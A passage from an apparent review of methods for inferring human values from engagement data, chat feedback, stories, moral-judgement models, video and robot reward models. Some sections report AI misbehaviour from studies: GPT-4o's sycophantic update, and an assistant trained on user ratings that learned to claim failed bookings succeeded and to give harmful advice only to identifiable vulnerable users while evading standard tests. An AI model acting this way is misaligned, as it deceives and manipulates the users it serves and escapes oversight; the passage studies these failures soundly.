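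Both changes lengthen the session by four items, but one increases the benefit and the other removes most of it. If the platform tested both and measured only session length, it would find no difference between them.

Suppose the platform keeps making the content harder to stop watching. Sessions grow to 15 items, at which point the user gains nothing from them, and any further increase makes the user quit the platform. The platform would see engagement rise steadily and then suddenly drop to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues think this may be why people who delete their accounts are often among the heaviest users.

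Users' behaviour between sessions can help distinguish the two cases. Suppose a friend moves in nearby, giving the user better things to do and raising W to 1.1. A visit is now worth −0.4 with the content that is hard to stop watching, so the user stays away, but it is still worth 5.6 with the more interesting content. In this example, whether someone comes back when they have a good alternative is better evidence than how long they stay.

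More engagement isn't always bad in the model. If content that is harder to stop watching is also more enjoyable, engagement and benefit to the user can rise together before they diverge. A platform can't tell from session lengths alone when they diverge.

The model also treats system 2's preferences as the person's real ones, which is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann described. This seems reasonable for potato chips, but it would be harder to defend for someone whose considered plan is to work every evening and whose impulse is to ring their sister. The model also assumes that system 2 accurately predicts how much it will get out of a visit. Many people may be wrong about this, since Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which people who gave up social media were no less happy, and some were happier.

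### Thumbs up

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT let users rate an answer with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Although these ratings are users' stated opinions, they may not solve the problem with engagement, because users give them straight after reading the answer.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update within days. The new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes several changes that had each looked beneficial, including the addition of users' ratings to the rewards used in training. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It thinks the ratings probably added to the problem, because users sometimes favour answers that agree with them. This was an early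 assessment, and OpenAI didn't report an experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings.

The pre-launch checks had a similar weakness. The small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI sided with the users and launched the update. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

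Ratings of Claude, Anthropic's assistant, show a related pattern. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines conversations that could have distorted a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Users gave these conversations a higher share of thumbs up than average. Where the distortion had apparently happened, ratings were well below average if it affected value judgements or actions, but still above average if it affected beliefs about reality. This is likely because people can regret a message they sent, but don't know they have a reason to complain when they have come to believe something false.

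A system trained on user ratings can also learn to get better ratings by misleading users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a small language model towards answers that earned a thumbs up and away from those that earned a thumbs down. Other language models played the users. In one test, the assistant tried to book a trip but the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the error and reacted badly when the assistant mentioned it, so the assistant learned to say that the booking had gone through.

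The researchers then used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The assistant stopped lying about bookings and started talking users out of them, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This behaviour was harder to detect and arguably not much better for users who wanted to travel.

In another test, only 2% of the simulated users would reward the assistant for encouraging things like drug use. The assistant learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encouraged them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language didn't detect the change. An average over all users would hardly show it either, because it affected so few of them.

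No real people took part, and the researchers wrote descriptions that made the vulnerable users fairly easy to recognise, although they report that the result didn't depend on calling those users gullible. The experiments show that this kind of training can produce manipulation, but not how often it does so in real products. They also show that a chat assistant can influence what people believe and then collect their opinion of the result. Barnes and colleagues didn't face this problem to the same degree, because what a navigation app can influence is which road people take.

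### What people say in the next message

Users also react in words, by writing "that's wrong", asking the same question again or explaining what they wanted. These reactions contain more information than a thumbs down, because users often say what they would have preferred.

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) looked for such reactions in two public collections of conversations, WildChat and LMSYS. WildChat's users got free access to GPT models in exchange for sharing their conversations, while LMSYS comes from a site where people compare anonymous chatbots. In longer conversations, more than half of the later messages contained feedback, and very little of it was praise.

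Praise meant different things in the two collections. In WildChat, it tended to follow clear and demanding requests, so it may well have meant that the answer was good. In LMSYS, it tended to follow poor requests, many of them attempts to make the chatbot break its own rules, and users praised the chatbot to encourage it. The meaning of praise could therefore depend on why people had come to the site.

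Liu and colleagues therefore concentrated on complaints. They gave each complaint to a stronger model, asked it to write a better answer and trained on the result. This helped with short test questions but not with longer, more complex ones, and they concluded that feedback is a noisy training signal.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, disagree and argue that the fault lies mainly in how researchers judge the answers. They planted errors in good answers and asked two models to improve the answers, with and without feedback. They also ran the test on complaints from real conversations. The table shows how often the models fixed the problem.

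| | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Large model, planted errors | 86% | 96% |
| Small model, planted errors | 43% | 78% |
| Large model, real complaints | 70% | 89% |
| Small model, real complaints | 26% | 53% |

Feedback helped every time, but when a language model judged the two improved answers without being shown the complaint, it often chose the wrong one. For real complaints that the large model could fix only with feedback, the judge preferred the fixed answer 34% of the time. Liu and colleagues' results hint at the same problem. On LMSYS, their scoring model preferred answers written with feedback over answers written from scratch in 19% of cases when it wasn't shown the complaint, and in 48% when it was.

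Don-Yehiya and colleagues have the stronger case on whether complaints contain useful information, at least for planted errors. Human checkers largely agreed with the automatic test of whether a model had fixed those errors, but they agreed with it only weakly on real conversations, so the figures for real conversations are less reliable.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues also found that only 48% of the real complaints would apply to everyone who asked the same question. In one of their examples, a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says that it should be vegan. This is strong evidence about what that user wants, but a learner that treated it as a general lesson would give vegan recipes to everyone who asked for pasta. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) use such personal information in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* by combining people's follow-up messages with a profile based on their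 earlier conversations. Their models followed instructions and adapted to individual users better than the alternatives they tested.

Training can also work with little selection of the data. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) reports that training on about 14,000 WildChat conversations improved a model on every test the researchers used. Training on a random sample of the same size still improved the model's ability to follow instructions, but made it slightly worse at maths and coding.

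All this is evidence about what people wanted from an answer. If someone asks for a harsher message to an ex-partner and then complains that the draft is too polite, the log clearly shows what they were trying to do, but not whether they would regret it a week later.

### Why routes are easier than feeds

Every trip in Google's data had a known destination, so the learner only had to infer what drivers cared about along the way, such as time, distance and road quality. Someone who opens a feed, however, hasn't specified a goal and may not have one.

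A map can also list a driver's alternatives, apart from the occasional gate, and drivers soon find out how their choice turned out, since the average drive in the Google data lasted 13 minutes. Someone who takes a bad route to work can try another the next day, so their later choices will reflect what they learned. But a person who loses an hour's sleep every night to videos may take months to notice the effect, and someone who receives flattering advice may never trace the consequences back to it.

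Platforms also differ in how much they influence their users. A navigation app can only recommend roads that exist, but a feed can select from hundreds of millions of posts, and a chat assistant can write something new for each person. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to a party host who can engineer the potato chips to make guests eat as many as possible.

These differences also exist within a single platform. Someone who searches for a video about fixing a dripping tap has a clear goal and will soon know whether the advice worked. The best video might be the one they stop watching after 40 seconds because they have seen which way to turn the valve. The short viewing time would count against that video, even though the lack of a second search would suggest that it helped.

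An experiment could measure how much a navigation app influences its users. In the invented example where half the drivers do as the app suggests, 15% take the coast road when the app recommends the fast one. If the app recommended the coast road to a random group of drivers, 65% of them would take it. The difference of 50 percentage points is the share who follow the app either way. The 15% must then come from the other half, so 30% of those drivers choose the coast for themselves, and the learner could use that figure to recover the original value of the view. The same experiment on a feed would show which videos keep people watching, but the platform would still have to ask them whether they were glad they watched.

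## What can be learned from written text?

Logs seldom record why someone did something, but people often explain themselves in writing. A learner can use text in four ways. It can treat text as an account of what people do, such as a story about a trip to the pharmacy, or as a statement of what someone approves of, such as "It's rude to jump the queue". It can also treat writing as behaviour, because the writer chose each word. Finally, it can use a large body of text as background knowledge for interpreting behaviour recorded elsewhere, such as Ana's detour to the bakery.

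### Accounts of what people did

If a robot has to fetch a prescription as quickly as possible, its best plan may be to rob the pharmacy. Georgia Tech uses this example to explain the work of two of its researchers, Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison. In *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents*, they suggested in 2016 that a machine could learn a culture's unspoken values from its stories. Their method turns stories into rewards:

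1. Crowdworkers each write a short account of an ordinary trip to the pharmacy.
2. Software groups sentences with similar meanings into events, such as "go to the bank", and discards sentences that fit no group.
3. The software compares every pair of events to find out which has to come first and which two never occur in the same story. The result is a *plot graph*, a map of the ways the trip can go.
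4. The software writes out every story the graph allows as a branching tree.
5. A simulated agent learns by trial and error, and earns a reward whenever it does something that continues one of these stories. Its place in the tree is part of its state, so it can't keep earning the same reward by walking in and out of the bank.

Harrison and Riedl (2016) tried this in *Towards Learning From Stories*, using a small grid world with a house, a bank, a clinic, a doctor's office and a pharmacy. For each story event, the agent earned 10 points multiplied by the share of stories that contained it, and it lost 1 point for every other step. The agent could steal the money and the medicine, which took fewer steps than getting them honestly. After 200,000 practice runs, it saw a doctor, withdrew money, paid for the medicine and went home. If it failed to get a prescription, it bought a weaker medicine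 that didn't need one.

The experiment shows that rewards of this kind can prevent theft. It didn't test whether accounts from real crowdworkers would produce the right rewards, because the researchers drew the plot graph by hand and generated the 213 stories from it.

A follow-up by Harrison, Banerjee and Riedl, *Learning from Stories*, asked 83 people to watch replays and say which agent acted more like a human. The story-trained agent won 74 of 108 comparisons with an agent rewarded only for bringing the medicine home, and lost 20. Against an agent modelled on human players, it won 14 of 91 and lost 42. These judgements were noisy, since 12 of 33 people preferred one agent to the other when both agents did exactly the same thing.

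Harrison and Riedl point out that their method only marks out a range of acceptable behaviour, whereas IRL tries to reproduce the examples. The agent never learns why anyone wants medicine or what is wrong with theft. It follows a script, and it avoids cheating only if the script covers every point where it could cheat.

The follow-up tested this by deleting one event at a time. Most deletions did no harm, but the agent stole when the deleted event was "withdraw money", "buy strong drugs" or "buy weak drugs". Buying took one more step than stealing, and no reward offset the extra step after the deletion. The agent could also steal when the software matched the event "buy strong drugs" to two actions, purchasing the drugs and simply picking them up.

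The weighting of events adds to the problem. Harrison and Riedl assume that important events appear in more stories, but the follow-up acknowledges that storytellers also leave out steps they consider obvious. If getting money honestly took three extra steps, such as queueing and showing a card, an agent with the same rewards would steal the money unless more than a fifth of the stories mentioned withdrawing it. The agent could also learn to value unnecessary steps. *Reading the Room* (2026) describes how children often copy unnecessary actions because they take them to be the norm. Similarly, if many stories included a stop for coffee on the way to the pharmacy, the agent would earn points for stopping too.

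Later researchers wanted examples of bad conduct as well as good. In *Learning Norms from Stories* (2019), Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues used *Goofus & Gallant*, an American children's comic strip in which Gallant always behaves properly and Goofus never does, so the examples are already labelled. They trained models to tell acceptable from unacceptable behaviour in written descriptions, then tested the models on two unrelated tasks with little or no further training. *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior* (2021) used such a classifier to steer agents that also had a task to complete.

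The comic doesn't state which rule Goofus breaks, so *Machine Learning Approaches for Principle Prediction in Naturally Occurring Stories* (2022) collected descriptions of it that paid participants wrote in their own words. *The Goofus & Gallant Story Corpus for Practical Value Alignment* (2025) then made naming the principle a task for the learner. A principle is more informative than a script because a rule against taking other people's things also applies outside the pharmacy.

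But someone still has to decide what counts as good behaviour. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), a review of methods for learning social norms, notes that all of them need a way to judge whether the agent complies. The comic strip's writers made that judgement, and their idea of an exemplary child reflected a particular Western society and period.

### Statements of what people approve of

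Delphi is a language model that predicts moral judgements. Given "helping a friend", it outputs "it's good", and given "helping a friend spread fake news", it outputs "it's bad". Jiang, Hwang and colleagues trained it on the Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million judgements (*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, 2025). About 1.5 million of these come from Social Chemistry, a collection of rules of thumb about everyday situations. The rest come from three smaller datasets of moral stories, clear-cut ethical cases and offensive social media posts. The annotators were mostly educated white Americans.

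The figure of 1.7 million is larger than the number of separate decisions people made, because the researchers derived some examples from others. For example, they used software to turn "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" into "it is rude to protect the feelings of others", and taught Delphi to reject the second version. They also combined the same actions with different descriptions of the situation.

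They started with a version of T5, a Google language model with 11 billion parameters, that had already been trained to answer common-sense questions. This matters because judging whether a child may touch an electric socket with a coin requires knowing what would happen. They then trained it to produce the annotators' verdicts, both as a category and in words.

Delphi matched people's judgements on 92.8% of examples it hadn't seen. GPT-3 matched 60.2%, or 82.8% when its prompt included some examples, and GPT-4 matched 79.5% without examples. These models are now several generations old. Delphi also had an advantage because it was trained on the same annotators' judgements. GPT-3's improvement suggests that it scored lower without examples partly because it lacked information about the kind of answer the annotators would give.

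Delphi reached 86.9% after training on only 0.1% of the Norm Bank, or about 1,700 examples. It had probably already learned much of what it needed from ordinary text and common-sense questions. It also handled changes of context well, judging that killing a bear is wrong, killing one to save a child is okay, and killing one to please a child is wrong.

Delphi sometimes failed in strange ways. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that it approved of spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's own children but called spending $15 billion wasteful. Visitors to the public website soon got it to produce racist and sexist statements. It also described eating with the left hand as normal in India, where many people find it offensive.

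Jiang and colleagues tested Delphi for prejudice with 8,094 statements that combined 38 human rights with 213 groups of people, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.3% of the statements overall, but 6.1% of those about groups defined by wealth or class. When the statements said "should have the right" instead, it rejected only 0.2%. A statement that people have a right can be read as a description of the world, where poor people often can't exercise their rights. The wording of a question therefore affects whether Delphi's answers reflect how things are or how people want them to be.

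### Does Delphi just average opinions?

*A word on machine ethics* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2022) is a rebuttal to Delphi's first version. One objection to the whole approach is that it pools the opinions of whoever happened to label the data and presents the result as a moral verdict. If 55% of annotators think it is fine to read a partner's messages and 45% think it is a betrayal, a single answer hides the disagreement, and the majority's view is not right just because more annotators hold it.

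Jiang and colleagues reply that Delphi describes people's judgements and doesn't prescribe a moral truth. They cite the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 that we could discover people's shared moral sense by collecting their judgements of many cases and looking for patterns. They argue that this leaves less room for researchers' own values than writing down rules would. They also point to evidence that philosophical intuitions are fairly stable across demographic groups and that moral systems around the world have much in common.

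They agree that averaging isn't enough. Rawls later argued that principles of justice and common opinion should each correct the other. Following this idea, they collected new labels for 78,131 questions that people had asked the public version, many of them about race and gender. Adding these to the training data reduced the share of human rights statements that the model rejected from 1.3% to 0.7%.

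The reply is convincing as long as Delphi only predicts what these annotators would say. But to count the 1.3% as errors, Jiang and colleagues had to rank the Universal Declaration of Human Rights above whatever the annotators' judgements implied. That ranking is a sensible normative assumption, but the researchers supplied it. Learning what a particular person values would take a further step, because that person may be among the 45%.

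### Writing as behaviour

Text fits the formal requirements of IRL surprisingly well. Language models handle text in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the new state is the old text with that token added. A learner therefore knows the outcome of every action and the full list of alternatives (the model's vocabulary), which is more than video or diaries provide.

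A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which makes it a policy. The usual training raises the probability of the token the writer chose, so it is imitation learning. So is *supervised fine-tuning*, a later step in which developers train the model on good answers to questions. A weakness of imitation learning is that small mistakes accumulate, because the model has learned to continue a person's text but in use has to continue its own, including any errors.

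Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether IRL would do better. They define each token's reward by the formula in Cao and colleagues' theorem, apart from a setting for the noise level. The formula includes the value of the next state, so it accounts for where the token leads. They add a penalty on the square of this reward to ordinary imitation training, which pushes the model to match the human text while keeping the implied rewards small. With the penalty set to zero, the method is ordinary imitation.

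On summaries, translations and school maths problems, the gains in quality over imitation were small. In tests with T5 models, the answers also became noticeably more varied. The researchers then checked whether the learned rewards could be used to distinguish good answers from bad ones. The table shows the rank correlation between the total reward for an answer and a standard measure of its quality.

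| Task | Measure of quality | IRL | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Overlap with a person's summary | 0.64 | −0.05 |
| Translation | Overlap with a reference translation | 0.43 | −0.05 |
| Maths | Correct final answer | 0.17 | −0.02 |

This is a clear improvement, but the IRL version also trained on some of the model's own attempts, which provided weaker answers to compare with the human ones. Two of the three measures also reward similarity to a reference text. The correlation is weakest for maths, the only task measured by whether the answer was right.

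Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) proved in *Beyond Imitation* that ordinary fine-tuning is a special case of IRL, so a fine-tuned model contains an implicit reward for every token. To extract it, they take the log-probability the finished model gives a token and subtract the log-probability from a copy saved halfway through training. A token scores highly if the second half of training made it more likely. In one example, they changed the multiplier in a correct calculation of overtime pay from 1.2 to 2.2, and the reward dropped at the wrong digit.

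They then trained four models further on these rewards. GPT-4o judged the new models' answers to three sets of questions against those of the original fine-tuned models, and the new models won between 55% and 67% of the time. Without the subtraction, the reward still explained the demonstrations, but models trained on it won only 40% to 51% of the time. These models learned to write short answers, because a log-probability is never above zero and so every extra token lowers the total.

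These results provide little evidence about human writers, because language models produced many of the 100,000 example answers and a language model also judged the outcome. A reward function inferred from such examples partly reflects what earlier models tended to write.

Adversarial methods, which train a judge to tell expert answers from the model's own, have also returned. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) reports that this approach nearly matched training with an automatic answer checker on Countdown, a number puzzle, and that on poetry writing, where no checker exists, it clearly beat the other methods tested. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) infers rewards for the individual steps of an expert's reasoning. In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026), the only reward is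 the judge's estimate of the probability that an answer is one of the reference answers.

This approach suits tasks where good examples are easier to collect than to score, as is the case for much of what people value. But the judge may reward anything that distinguishes an expert's poem from a machine's, including punctuation habits. *Escaping the Verifier* lists a more interpretable reward as future work.

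Even a perfect reward function of this kind would explain only why a writer chose certain words. A crime novelist who writes a convincing threat wants a good scene and doesn't want to hurt anyone. The text so far is also only part of the writer's situation, which includes the deadline, the intended reader and the writer's knowledge. A finished page also omits the sentences the writer deleted, although those deletions might be the best evidence of what the writer was trying to achieve.

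### Text as background knowledge

A learner trained on a wide range of text can infer likely reasons for people's actions. Jiang and colleagues used such inferences in an extended version of Delphi. Given "shooting a bear to save your child", the system splits the description into parts and generates paraphrases. For "kills a bear", a second language model, COMET, generates a likely motive (self-protection), a precondition (having a gun) and an impression of the person (brave). The system combines Delphi's verdicts on the parts with ten general moral rules, such as "do not kill", and searches for the overall verdict with the fewest contradictions.

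The extended version did 3.7% better than Delphi on questions designed to cause errors, and 2.0% worse on ordinary ones. These figures cover the whole system, so they don't show how much the suggested motives helped, or whether the motives were right. For example, self-defence is a reasonable guess at why someone killed a bear, but it would be wrong if that person was a trophy hunter.

The same kind of guess could supply the prior in Bayesian IRL. Suppose a language model rates smelling bread as three times as likely as needing a birthday cake to be the reason Ana went to the bakery. Her recorded walk is equally probable under both explanations, so the ratio is still three to one after the learner observes it. The result would seem to be learned from Ana, but the ratio would come only from what the model had learned from text about other people.

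Suggestions about features are safer, because behaviour can test them. In the driving example, a language model could propose that drivers might care about sea views, and drivers' choices at the two junctions would show how much they do. If the model proposed something irrelevant, such as the number of letters in the road's name, enough varied data would push its weight towards zero. Text is therefore most useful here for deciding what to measure, rather than for choosing between motives that lead to the same actions, where it is least reliable.

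### What text distorts

People write about unusual events much more often than ordinary ones. Suppose one pharmacy trip in a million is a robbery, and people write about half of the robberies but only one in 10,000 ordinary trips. Robberies then make up about one account in 200. A learner that applied the noisy choice formula to these accounts would put the value of robbery 5.3 below that of an ordinary trip, while the true frequencies imply a difference of 13.8. It would therefore greatly underestimate how strongly people prefer not to rob pharmacies. Asking crowdworkers to describe an ordinary trip avoids much of this problem, but it requires deliberate data collection.

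Text also mixes fact with fiction, as Steinhardt and Evans observe of books and videos. A learner that treated detective novels as records of real behaviour would greatly overestimate how often people commit murder. The same novels may still be good evidence of what people approve of, since the murderer is usually caught and readers are expected to welcome this.

Writers and annotators are rarely typical of the people a system will serve, and their views become outdated. *Reading the Room* argues that training data gives a model a single, fixed target while social expectations continue to change. Jiang and colleagues accept both points and call for data from a wider range of people and continuing consultation. Collecting more text from the same sources wouldn't help, because people who write little would still be missing.

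People often fail to live up to what they write. Someone may sincerely write that everyone should ring their parents once a week, yet ring their own twice a year. The gap could come from weakness of will, a wish to sound like a good child, or exceptions the writer didn't mention. Comparing the text with phone records would reveal the gap but not its cause, which a learner could then ask about.

But people give reasons in text, which is a great advantage over bare actions. Ana's trajectory to the bakery fitted four explanations equally well. A message to a friend saying "my turn to buy the office pastries, what a silly custom" would make the social norm by far the most likely explanation and show that she doesn't endorse it. Her stated reason might be false, since people prefer reasons that make them look good. But even an excuse would show what she expects her friend to accept.

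### Knowing what people value and acting on it

Accurate moral predictions don't make a system behave well on their own. Jiang and colleagues showed one way to use them to improve behaviour, by having Delphi help GPT-2, an older language model, write short stories. GPT-2 proposed several sentences and Delphi picked the most morally positive. Human raters scored the stories 12% to 31% higher than the strongest alternatives on qualities such as care and fairness, with no loss in the quality of the language. GPT-2 itself was unchanged and would have written as before without Delphi.

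A single model can also predict what people value while pursuing something else. Suppose the agent that stole from the pharmacy could predict that people disapprove of theft. If it still earned its reward only by getting home quickly, it would have no incentive to stop stealing. It might even use the prediction to avoid witnesses, much as Williams and colleagues' chat assistant identified the few users who would reward harmful advice.

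A test like Delphi's, in which a model judges written situations, measures only how well the model can predict people's judgements. Testing whether it acts on those judgements requires giving it a task in which the dishonest route is shorter, as the pharmacy researchers did, and observing which route it takes.

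## What can be learned from video?

Video can record ordinary behaviour that people seldom write about. For example, someone writing about a trip to the pharmacy will probably leave out waiting in the queue, but a camera in the shop will film it. Before IRL can use the footage, it has to be converted into states and actions.

Steinhardt and Evans give the example of a film of two co-pilots flying a plane. The pilots can read instruments and hear warnings that the camera may miss. A learner that ignores this missing information could mistake good decisions for errors, just as it could misjudge doctors' decisions if its database omitted blood pressure. The film also doesn't label the pilots' actions.

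Documentaries also jump forward in time. If a documentary about Alice's paper skipped the eight days she spent waiting, a learner would know that she finished but not that she put it off. If the editor instead cut most of the writing because it was dull, the learner would underestimate how much work the paper took, and so how much she wanted to finish it.

### When a movement counts as an action

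Deciding whether a reflex counts as an action requires an assumption about the person's values before the learner has inferred anything. Suppose someone attacks one of the pilots and he hits back by reflex. If the learner counts the blow as an action, the noisy choice formula treats it as chosen over the alternatives, and so as evidence that he values hitting back. If the learner leaves the blow out, it assumes that the blow shows nothing about his values.

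Steinhardt and Evans point out that ready-made action-recognition software builds in an answer to the contentious question of what counts as an action. More video wouldn't settle whether the pilot's hitting back counts, because that depends on what went on in his mind beforehand, which the learner never observes. Excluding all automatic behaviour would also be a mistake. A pilot who reacts to a stall warning without thinking may have trained for years to do so, and would fully endorse the reaction.

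### Labelling Minecraft videos

The problem of unlabelled actions is easier in a video game, where every action is a key press or a mouse movement. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, showed how to recover these actions from ordinary web videos of Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and build things. The team, mostly at OpenAI, proceeded in four steps:

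1. Paid players recorded their games along with every key press and mouse movement. The best labelling model used 1,962 hours of these recordings.
2. The researchers trained that model to work out the action at each moment from the frames before and after it. On recordings it hadn't seen, it identified key presses with 90.6% accuracy and explained 97% of the variation in mouse movements.
3. The model labelled about 70,000 hours of web video.
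4. A second model learned to predict each labelled action from the earlier frames alone, which made it a policy that could play the game.

Step 2 is much easier than step 4 because the labelling model can use later frames. If the inventory opens in the next frame, the player has just pressed the inventory key. Predicting that key press beforehand requires some idea of what the player is about to do. The labelling model needed about a hundredth as much data as a policy trained to copy the same recordings. Later tests suggested that 100 hours of recordings, costing about $2,000, would have been nearly enough.

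The researchers searched for web videos using phrases such as "minecraft survival for beginners" and rejected those whose titles or descriptions contained words like "multiplayer", "timelapse" or the name of a games console. This left about 270,000 hours. Crowdworkers then labelled 8,800 still images as clean or unclean. A clean image came from the normal survival mode and had no logos, adverts or inset video of the player's face. A classifier trained on these images picked out the 70,000 clean hours.

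This filter was sensible for teaching a machine to play, but some of what it removed would be useful for learning values. The inset video of the player's face may be the best evidence in the recording of whether they were enjoying themselves.

Labelling errors would also matter more for IRL than the 90.6% suggests. Suppose software labels the turns at the first junction in the driving example, where 88% of drivers take the fast road, and gets one turn in ten wrong. Its labels would show 80% taking the fast road. The learner would then put the value of a minute at 0.28 instead of 0.40, because it would treat the software's mistakes as the drivers' own.

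### What the Minecraft policy learned

The policy learned to chop down trees, make planks and sometimes build a crafting table, which players need to make most other things. It did this far less often than skilled players. Baker and colleagues then trained it further on two smaller sets of recordings. One contained about 3,000 hours of the web videos, selected by keywords such as "episode 1" and cut to the first five minutes. For the other, they paid players to build a basic house in ten minutes. The table shows how much more the policy collected or made after each kind of extra training.

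| | Selected web videos | House-building on request |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | 4.3 times as many | 7 times as many |
| Planks | 6.1 times as many | 59 times as many |
| Crafting tables | 2.5 times as many | 213 times as many |
| New skills | None | Making wooden and stone tools |

Recordings made on request changed the policy much more than recordings selected from the web. But the two sets differ in several ways, including clip length and label accuracy, so the table doesn't show how much of the difference came from giving players a task.

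All of this is imitation learning, and none of it recovers a reward function. The policy predicts that a player facing a tree will probably chop it, but that prediction holds whether the player needs wood for a house or likes chopping trees. The policy also can't follow a long plan from its beginning, because its input covers only the last 128 frames, which *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (2024) gives as 6.4 seconds of play.

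The videos taught the policy how to do things in the game, but the researchers chose its goal through rewards they added only at the next stage. The policy earned points for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe, a tool that usually takes skilled players more than 20 minutes to get. After more than a million practice games, a policy first trained on the web videos made the pickaxe in 2.5% of ten-minute games, compared with 12% for people with the same goal. A policy trained from scratch earned almost no points.

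### Inferring actions without labels

Minecraft has a complete list of possible actions, and paid players can record all the common ones, but nobody has such a list for a kitchen. Some methods therefore try to infer actions without any labelled recordings of people.

One approach lets the machine make its own labels. In a method by Torabi and colleagues (2018), which Baker and colleagues consider the closest to their own, the machine acts in the environment and records what it did and what changed. It uses this experience to label the videos, copies the labelled behaviour and then practises again. But it learns to recognise only what it has tried, so if it never manages to light a furnace, it may never recognise someone else lighting one.

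Another approach is to learn *latent actions*, which are unnamed codes for the changes between frames. Suppose a model has to predict what follows a frame of a hand next to a cup. The frame doesn't show whether the hand will lift the cup or push it away, so the model is also given a short code that distinguishes the two cases. After training on enough video, one code may stand for lifting and another for pushing, without labels for either. Edwards and colleagues (2019) learned a policy over such codes from unlabelled demonstrations, then matched the codes to real actions with a small amount of practice in the environment.

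A code like this stands for whatever can't be predicted from the first frame, which may be a passing bus or a shaking camera. Even a perfect set of codes wouldn't show what else the person could have done, which IRL also needs.

Much of the recent work on robots involves learning a reward directly from video frames. The robot then finds its own actions by trial and error, so researchers don't have to work out which muscles the person in the video moved.

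### Rewards from successful videos

*XIRL* (Zakka, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) is an early attempt to have robots learn from videos of people and other robots, whose bodies may work quite differently from the learner's. Asked to put five pens in a cup, a person will probably scoop them all up at once, while a robot with a two-fingered gripper may have to move them one by one. Copying the person's movements would be useless to the robot, but videos of the two would both start with pens on a table and end with pens in a cup.

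The method trains a neural network to turn each frame into a list of numbers, so that frames from the same stage of the task get similar lists. It does this by matching in both directions. It takes a frame from one video, finds the most similar frame in another, then looks for the frame in the first video most similar to that one. If it doesn't land back where it started, it adjusts the network. Nobody has to mark which frames correspond. The reward is then:

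r(s) = −(distance from φ(s) to g)² / κ

Here φ(s) is the list of numbers for the current frame, g is the average list for the last frames of all the videos, and κ is a constant that keeps the rewards to a convenient size. The more the scene looks like the end of a successful video, the higher the reward. In simulated tests, where the task was to sweep three objects into a marked zone, this reward also worked for bodies the network hadn't seen in training. In some cases the robot learned faster from this reward than from the true one, which counted only how much the robot had swept up by the end.

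Every video has to show a success, because the method would otherwise average failures into its representation of the goal. *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations* (2024) studies what to do when some videos show failures.

*XIRL* assumes that people wanted whatever their videos ended with, so despite its name, it doesn't explain their choices in the way that the methods in earlier sections do. Suppose the videos showed people walking to Ana's office, some along the river and some along the quicker main road. The network would learn to match the halfway points of the two routes and to ignore the scenery, just as it ignores the difference between a hand and a gripper. The machine would get no reward for walking by the river and would lose reward for each extra minute away from the office, so it would take the main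 road. The method discards whatever varies between successful demonstrators, and that can include what each of them cares about.

### Current robot reward models

Newer systems start from a vision-language model, which takes both images and text. The model estimates how well a robot's attempt at a task is going, based on video of the attempt and the written instruction.

*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 such models on 2,831 recordings of real robots. Each model scored the robot's progress in each attempt from 1 to 5, and people had checked the correct scores. No model did well across all the tasks. The researchers also trained two fairly small models on 45,000 scored recordings, and these came first and fourth. In trials on a real robot, training with the larger model's scores worked better than training with scores from Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, but not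 as well as training with scores from people.

Most robot recordings show successes, so Lee and colleagues had to create examples of failure. They paired videos of successful attempts with different instructions, so that a video of a robot putting a cup on a shelf became an example of failing to put it in the sink. They also cut videos short to show partly finished attempts. In simulation, robots performed better when trained with reward models that scored recordings more accurately, with a correlation of 0.83.

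Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, used real failures as well. They collected more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot, along with videos of people and simulations. They labelled progress in successful recordings by elapsed time, so a frame halfway through counted as 50% done. This is harder for a failed attempt, in which the robot might pick up a cup and then drop it, so the model also learned to pick the better of two recordings. No human had to judge these comparisons, because a successful attempt ranked above a failed one, a recording of the right task above a recording of the wrong one, and a video played forwards above the same video with a section reversed.

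*Robometer* put recordings in the right order more reliably than earlier models, with rank correlations 14% higher on average. It was 32% better at telling successful attempts from poor ones. Robots that learned using it succeeded 2.4 to 4.5 times as often as those using the best alternative. The progress labels are crude, since a person who spends half a video looking for a spoon is labelled 50% done when they find it, but the labels are evidently good enough to train robots.

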